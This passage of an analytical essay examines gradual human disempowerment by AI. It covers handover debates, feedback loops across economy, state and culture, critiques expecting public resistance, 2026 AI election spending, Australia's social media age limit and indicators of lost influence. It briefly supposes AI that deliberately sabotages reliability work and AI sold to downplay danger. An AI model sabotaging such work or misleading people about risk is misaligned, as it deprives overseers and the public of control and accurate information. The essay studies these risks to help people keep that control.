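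Amodei makes roughly the same distinction, between governing and doing a task. But a government consists largely of tasks. If a ministry automates drafting bills, then checking claims, then hearing appeals, it automates only one task each time, but people may end up governing very little of it. The distinction therefore rules out a formal transfer of power more clearly than it rules out gradual disempowerment.

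The dispute also bears on whether a handover would be voluntary. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take over running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think a takeover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who said he would prefer another outcome to rule by a benevolent AI but could see none once superintelligence existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds every alternative worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. If these people go along with a handover,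 it will be because they think other people's choices have left them no better option.

Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI, and writes that the public strongly opposes one. If that is right, a handover in the near future would mostly mean a small group giving away other people's influence, so the example of the driver who willingly gives up her own would have little bearing on it.

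### The charge of paternalism

Telling a contented person that she has lost something risks claiming to know what is good for her better than she does. For example, a bus driver who has worked split shifts for twenty years might never have liked union meetings, vote only out of duty, and be relieved that software now reads the manifestos for her. The people who urge her to stay involved are mostly academics, journalists and politicians, who have influence through work that is interesting and often well paid.

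John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force her to do anything. In 1958 Isaiah Berlin described how rulers evade this principle. They claim to know what a person's "real" self wants, ignore what he actually says, and coerce him in the name of that self. Critics can use the idea of adaptive preferences in the same way. They believe the driver if she complains about her adviser but blame conditioning if she praises it, so nothing she says could count against their view. A law that stopped her delegating would also overrule one of the few decisions about her life she had made entirely on purpose. People have always delegated decisions to doctors, spouses and political parties. A nun vows to obey her superiors for life, and hardly anyone thinks the state should forbid it.

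Forcing people to keep private decisions that they would rather hand over is paternalistic. That objection is much weaker where choices affect others. A student who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok wants other people's cooperation, which she can't get by acting alone, rather than protection from her own weakness. A ban would still take the app from students who enjoy it, but that is a conflict between people's interests, and societies settle such conflicts by voting. Voters who let a government automate its courts also decide for their children, who have no say.

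Mill did not think society should respect a person's choice to sell herself into slavery. He argued that society respects people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and that this reason disappears if a choice ends that freedom for good. By the same reasoning, the driver's decision to follow an adviser deserves respect as long as she can change her mind, and a permanent handover would need far stronger grounds. The law lets a nun leave her convent, but the driver can leave her adviser only if there are still offices where a person will hear her claim, lawyers who can read the rules, and friends who remember how to manage without an adviser. Preserving these alternatives forces nobody to use them, but it costs money, and people who are happy with their machines will ask why they should pay.

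## Whether the losses reinforce one another or provoke correction

If people lose influence in the economy, their influence over government and culture could weaken too, making further losses easier. The first loss could also make them angry enough to reverse it. For example, people who won't pay today to keep human clerks and lawyers might change their minds once software starts rejecting their appeals, but by then they may have less power to bring the clerks back.

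### How losses could spread

One might expect the economy, the state and culture to keep one another in check, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this for three reasons:

1. The links between these systems carry harm as readily as help. A company can lobby for a safety law or against one.
2. Using one system to repair another shifts the burden onto the system that does the repairing.
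3. The same incentives to replace people act on all three systems.

It is hard to dispute that the economy, culture and politics influence one another, but this alone does little to show that losses of human influence in one would reinforce losses in the others. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco companies, which for decades used their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. The same links later helped spread the correction that made smoking much less common.

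Shared incentives are a more serious problem because they can make several safeguards fail together. Companies profit from opposing AI regulation, governments want AI for military and economic advantage, and some people with close relationships to chatbots want others to accept those relationships. These pressures are not equally strong, though. A government may automate its army for fear of a rival, but people who keep human friends face no comparable threat.

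*Memetic Capture* describes a loop that starts with culture. Distorted culture produces distorted politics, which produces bad economic rules, which speed up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Such a loop needn't end in collapse. Suppose a shock costs people 1 point of influence, and every trip round the loop causes a further loss g times as large as the one before. If g is less than 1,

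total loss = 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

With g at 0.5 the total loss is 2 points, and with g at 0.9 it is 10. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. In a loop of four steps that each pass on 80 per cent of a disturbance, g is about 0.41 and the total is only 1.7 points. For the total to reach 10, each step would have to pass on about 97 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think g is above zero, but they don't estimate its size, which determines whether the result is a setback or a catastrophe.

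### A loop that starts at a bus depot

Here is one such loop, with invented numbers:

1. A bus company replaces 800 of its 1,000 drivers with software. It saves $60,000 a year on each, or $48 million.
2. The drivers' union collects $500 a year from each member, so its income falls from $500,000 to $100,000.
3. The company used to spend $500,000 a year on lobbying and campaigns, as much as the union's whole income. It adds 1 per cent of its savings and now has almost ten times as much to spend as the union.
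4. The legislature passes a law that lets buses run without human supervisors and stops cities from adding rules of their own.
5. Other companies automate, and their unions shrink too. When the next bill comes up, fewer workers can strike against it, and the former drivers have scattered and are harder to organise.

Companies spend heavily to change labour law. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and similar firms spent more than $200 million on a Californian ballot measure that let them treat drivers as contractors rather than employees. They outspent their opponents about ten to one and won nearly 59 per cent of the vote. Five years later the state gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions, in a deal that also cut the companies' insurance costs. This partial correction came while the companies still needed drivers. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several Californian cities, so the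 right to unionise may soon be of little use to drivers.

The weakest part of the feedback loop is the assumption that people who lose income also lose political power. The 800 former drivers can still vote, and losing their jobs gives them a new reason to do so.

### When the state replaces wages

If the government pays every former driver a basic income, the bus driver who used to pay $10,000 a year in tax now receives $30,000. This solves her economic problem, but the government no longer depends on her for revenue, and she depends on it to live. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic safety now depends entirely on the state treating them well.

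Governments have used such dependence before. During Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, ruling-party workers set up booths near polling stations where voters could scan the state cards that many used to receive benefits. President Maduro had suggested there might be a reward. The ballot was secret, but people who relied on government food parcels could hardly be sure that not voting was safe.

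A payment that goes automatically to everyone is much harder to use as a threat than a food parcel that an official can withhold. Most corrections also work by shifting responsibility from one group to another. When Parliament limited children's hours in British factories in 1833, it gave government inspectors the job of protecting the children, which had been left to employers and parents. There were too few inspectors at first, but the protection grew stronger over the century.

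Parliament, however, was not losing its reasons to care about workers at the time. Under maximal automation, the state would take on feeding people just as it stopped needing their taxes and labour. Burden-shifting is therefore most dangerous if the same incentives act on both systems.

*Memetic Capture* proposes requiring official approval for new cultural systems, which shifts the burden in the same way. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would make it harder for officials to misuse their power of approval, but would also expose the government to whatever had shaped citizens' opinions.

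### The missing resistance

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks forecasts of this kind leave out the corrective reactions that usually occur. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society breaks down. Both include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, people appear in these scenarios as onlookers, with job losses leading to weaker unions but never to riots, new parties or a ban.

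Jedlička gives several reasons to expect more of them. People act on what they believe is happening, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. A forecast of disempowerment could instead prevent what it predicts by frightening people into action. People also often fight to regain a freedom they feel is being taken away. He imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI opposing a bloc of people who have lost theirs. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely.

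Jedlička calls the possible turning point the "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when AI begins to advance beyond human control or understanding. A social singularity would occur when people's reactions to that prospect became strong enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before such AI arrived.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss correction at length and propose remedies such as human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they treat correction mostly as something for researchers and governments to design. They say little about what angry people would do unprompted, beyond expecting AI surveillance to stop unrest early.

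History supports Jedlička's view that people resist, but gives less reason to expect them to win. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the movement collapsed. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 also lost, and courts transported hundreds of them to Australia. Yet the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the following year. Parliament extended the vote in 1832.

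Jedlička's more recent example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. After almost five months, the studios agreed that they could neither make writers use AI nor treat its output as a writer's work. The strike is good evidence that workers can still correct the course of automation, but only while employers need them, as the studios needed scripts.

Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacked, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out. His critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

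### Waiting until the danger is visible

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would be better placed to stop a gradual loss of influence than a seizure of power by AI systems or a small group. They would understand the gradual loss far better once it had begun, they could use powerful AI to help them respond, and if everyone were losing influence, everyone would have a strong motive to stop it. With a seizure of power, people might notice too late, and the plotters would resist any attempt to stop them. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

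He adds that the most distinctive version of the danger may not last long enough to do its damage. It requires AI that is slightly unreliable for years but never tries to take over. During those years, companies could use millions of AI systems to try to make AI more reliable. They would either succeed, which would remove the problem, or fail, probably because of something more serious, such as deliberate sabotage by the AI.

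However, people may lose the means to respond before they feel the need. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside a government. Officials spend their time on crises that attract attention. Analysts who could have spotted slower problems get moved to emergency work or leave. The government hands more decisions to AI because its own staff can no longer make them well, and eventually it has nobody left who could take those decisions back.

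In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. Those figures follow from assumptions he chose, so they illustrate his argument but are not evidence for it. His remedies are more useful. He suggests protecting the budgets of offices that work on prevention, requiring people to deliberate over the most important decisions, and limiting corporate spending on politics so that economic trouble spreads less easily to the state.

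Motive and means can both be put in a toy formula. Let d be the fraction of their influence that people have lost, and suppose their motive to respond grows with d while their means shrink in proportion. Then

strength of response = d × (1 − d).

The response is 0.09 when people have lost a tenth of their influence, rises to 0.25 at one half, and falls back to 0.09 at nine tenths. Davidson's argument fits the rising half of this curve, and Sahoo's fits the falling half. Waiting is reasonable only if people can tell roughly where they are on the curve. The peak could come much earlier than halfway if a few losses, such as control of the police, matter more than the rest.

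Davidson's own scenario, in which rival companies compete using slightly unreliable AI, gives another reason for doubt. In it, people who profit from the AI gradually adopt beliefs that justify using it. They stop wanting to hear about the danger, so companies sell them AI that plays it down. The danger develops slowly enough to give people plenty of time to respond, but they get used to it instead.

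Governments have curbed some slow-growing dangers and let others get worse. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Governments have known about climate change for decades, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990. Only a few companies made the ozone-destroying gases, and they could soon sell substitutes, whereas whole economies ran on fossil fuels. An economy that ran on AI would be more like the climate case.

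### AI money in the American midterms

The elections of November 2026 tested the step in the bus-depot loop where companies turn money into policy. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates, spent $79 million for or against AI across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $72.3 million. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that wanted stronger rules or opposed the industry's power spent $44.4 million.

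| Groups | Main sources of money | What they want | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light rules and one national law that overrides the states' | Lost all three competitive races that Gage lists |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
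| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so AI companies were paying for both sides of the argument about regulating them.

The results depended more on party than on money. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and in contested seats both networks mostly did well with the Democrats they backed and badly with the Republicans. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Gage credits the two anti-industry groups with 11 wins out of 11, but this counts one Ohio senator twice because both groups opposed the same person, and nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans in a bad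 year for their party. Gage also warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave.

A Democratic primary in New York is a clearer case, because party affiliation couldn't decide the result. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the industry's spending helped defeat Bores, it didn't produce a nominee who opposed regulation.

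It is also unclear how much voters cared about AI. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI didn't decide votes outside some local contests. Both can be right, because someone may care a great deal about AI and still vote for her usual party.

Data centres were the exception, with voters going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter and that voters in Perry, Ohio, put limits on data centres that seek tax breaks. These votes changed local law directly, and a ban in a charter is harder to undo than an ordinary rule. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about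 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a company that can't build in Edgewater can build elsewhere. People also object to data centres largely because of electricity bills, water and noise, which they notice at home, whereas a gradual loss of influence has no comparably noticeable effects.

It is too early to say whether the elections changed national law. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards within months, partly because its members now have less reason to fear the industry's money. In *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) points out that President Trump can veto any bill and reports that analysts expect investment in AI to stay strong in 2027. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Congresswoman Trahan (2026) urges her fellow Democrats not to wait for the next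 presidential election.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that AI groups were also changing tactics because of hostility from both parties. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and intends to spend in 2028.

The cryptocurrency industry shows how quickly such influence can be gained and lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, writes that the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for defeating the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. The industry spent $64 million opposing him in 2026, but he won. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was favoured, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White explains that backing likely winners rewards loyal politicians and makes the group look stronger than it is. A high win rate is therefore a poor sign of influence, though politicians who believe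 the group is powerful may still vote as the industry wishes.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The companies closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. The governments of Denmark, France, Malaysia and other countries announced plans for similar limits.

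Children's behaviour changed much less. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is tracking the law's effects for two years and published its first results in July 2026. More than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the law took effect. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) reports that weak age checks had let most under-16s keep their accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with an account fell from 52 to 42 per cent, with clear drops on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Children can watch some videos without an account, which helps explain why use fell so little.

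Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) adds that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often in March as they had before the law, and that their parents knew less about what they did there. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in chatbot use, so the children didn't turn to chatbots instead.

These results don't rule out effective age limits. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok wanted their friends to leave too, and a limit that most children evade doesn't achieve that. A thirteen-year-old who obeys it still misses what her classmates post. The law has lasted so far. In iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), the government compares it to the minimum drinking age, which teenagers also break and which few people want to abolish.

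To enforce the age limit effectively, platforms would have to learn more about everyone's age, including adults', and Australians would have to trust the companies and the regulator with that information.

### Addictive design in Europe and in American courts

European regulators have acted directly against features designed to keep users engaged. TikTok had a scheme that gave users points for watching videos. After the European Commission opened an investigation, the company withdrew the scheme from the European Union and promised not to bring it back. The Commission made that promise binding in August 2024, so the change, though small, appears durable.

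In February 2026 the Commission went further and reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke EU law. It suggested that the company might have to switch off endless scrolling over time. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary view doesn't oblige a company to change anything, so it matters mainly as a threat. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

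In the United States, the legal response has come through the courts. Platforms have broad protection from lawsuits over what users post, so families and states have sued over how the products work and what companies said about their safety. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said the apps had harmed her as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety. The companies said they would appeal.

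Even the larger sum is less than Meta's average daily revenue. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and a company that expects to lose many of them has a reason to redesign its product. Two companies made changes before any verdict. Instagram gave teenagers stricter default settings in 2024, and Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for minors after families sued it. But damages only compensate for past harm, and a successful appeal could still remove the incentive to redesign.

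### School bans

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Only a few months have passed, so it isn't yet clear whether teachers enforce the bans or whether students use chatbots at home instead.

New York had already blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but it dropped the ban that May, when its chancellor said the first reaction came from fear. The new ban may last longer, because the district has had more than three years to see how pupils use the software. But schools are under pressure to prepare children for jobs that involve AI, and that pressure will grow if more employers adopt it.

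### Measuring lost influence

This pushback is evidence against any forecast in which people passively watch. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the people who pushed back still had jobs, votes that politicians feared, and courts with human juries. In the terms of the toy formula, they have lost little so far. They also wanted lower bills or safer children, and almost nobody was campaigning to keep human influence for its own sake.

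Better measurements could show whether the losses are reinforcing one another or provoking correction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control may escape notice until people have given up authority, and suggests tracking them over long periods. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system. The table pairs most of these indicators with readings that would support either outcome.

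| Indicator | Can researchers measure it now? | Would suggest reinforcement | Would suggest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Yes, from official statistics | Falls for years as AI spreads, and new laws don't stop it | Recovers after new laws or union agreements |
| AI's share of the economy, separate from labour and other capital | Not reliably, because national accounts don't separate it | Rises while people direct less of the spending | Rises while people still decide what the income buys |
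| Major company decisions and spending that AI handles without human approval | Barely, since few firms publish this | Grows even where the law requires approval | Stops growing where the law requires approval |
| Machine-made share of what people read, hear and watch | Partly for text and music, poorly for video | Rises even where people can see the labels and choose | Falls once people can see the labels and choose |
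| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Partly, through surveys and chat records | Heavy users see less and less of other people | Heavy users go on to see more of other people |
| Length and complexity of laws | Length easily, complexity roughly | Laws outgrow what legislators can read | Legislatures set limits and keep to them |
| AI's role in courts, ministries and police | Patchily | Appeals to a human become rarer or fail more often | People use such appeals and win some of them |
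| How often public opinion changes policy | Yes, but years late | Majorities lose more often, even on issues they care about | Majorities win and the laws survive the next election |

The last row comes closest to measuring human influence, and researchers already have a baseline. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared public opinion with what the American government did on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for what rich people and organised groups wanted, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most of those issues, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. Finding the same result in a future study would not show that AI had caused it, because the original data end in 2002. Researchers would have to show that policy had become less responsive to average citizens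 where governments and companies had automated the most.

Other indicators have similar problems. The labour share may fall because of trade or monopoly, or stay steady while people do work nobody would miss. Sharma and colleagues can measure how often conversations with a chatbot risk distorting someone's beliefs, but one week of one company's records can't show a trend. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows how to distinguish AI that helps people act from AI that replaces them, or where the point of no return is.

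The order of events would reveal more than any single number. If the loop at the bus depot holds more widely, an industry will automate first, then its owners' share of political spending will rise, then laws that favour them will pass, and then the industry will automate further. Researchers could look for that sequence by comparing industries or American states that automate at different speeds. If laws that protect workers follow automation more often than laws that favour owners, and are still in force ten years later, Jedlička's view would look much stronger.

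None of the indicators in the table directly measures whether people could take a task back from AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats that ability as the difference between a temporary loss and a permanent one, so it needs its own test. A ministry could switch off its AI for a day each year and have staff process claims by hand, as hospitals rehearse for computer failures. If staff processed fewer claims each year, the ministry would know, while it still had people to train, that it was losing the ability to manage without the software.
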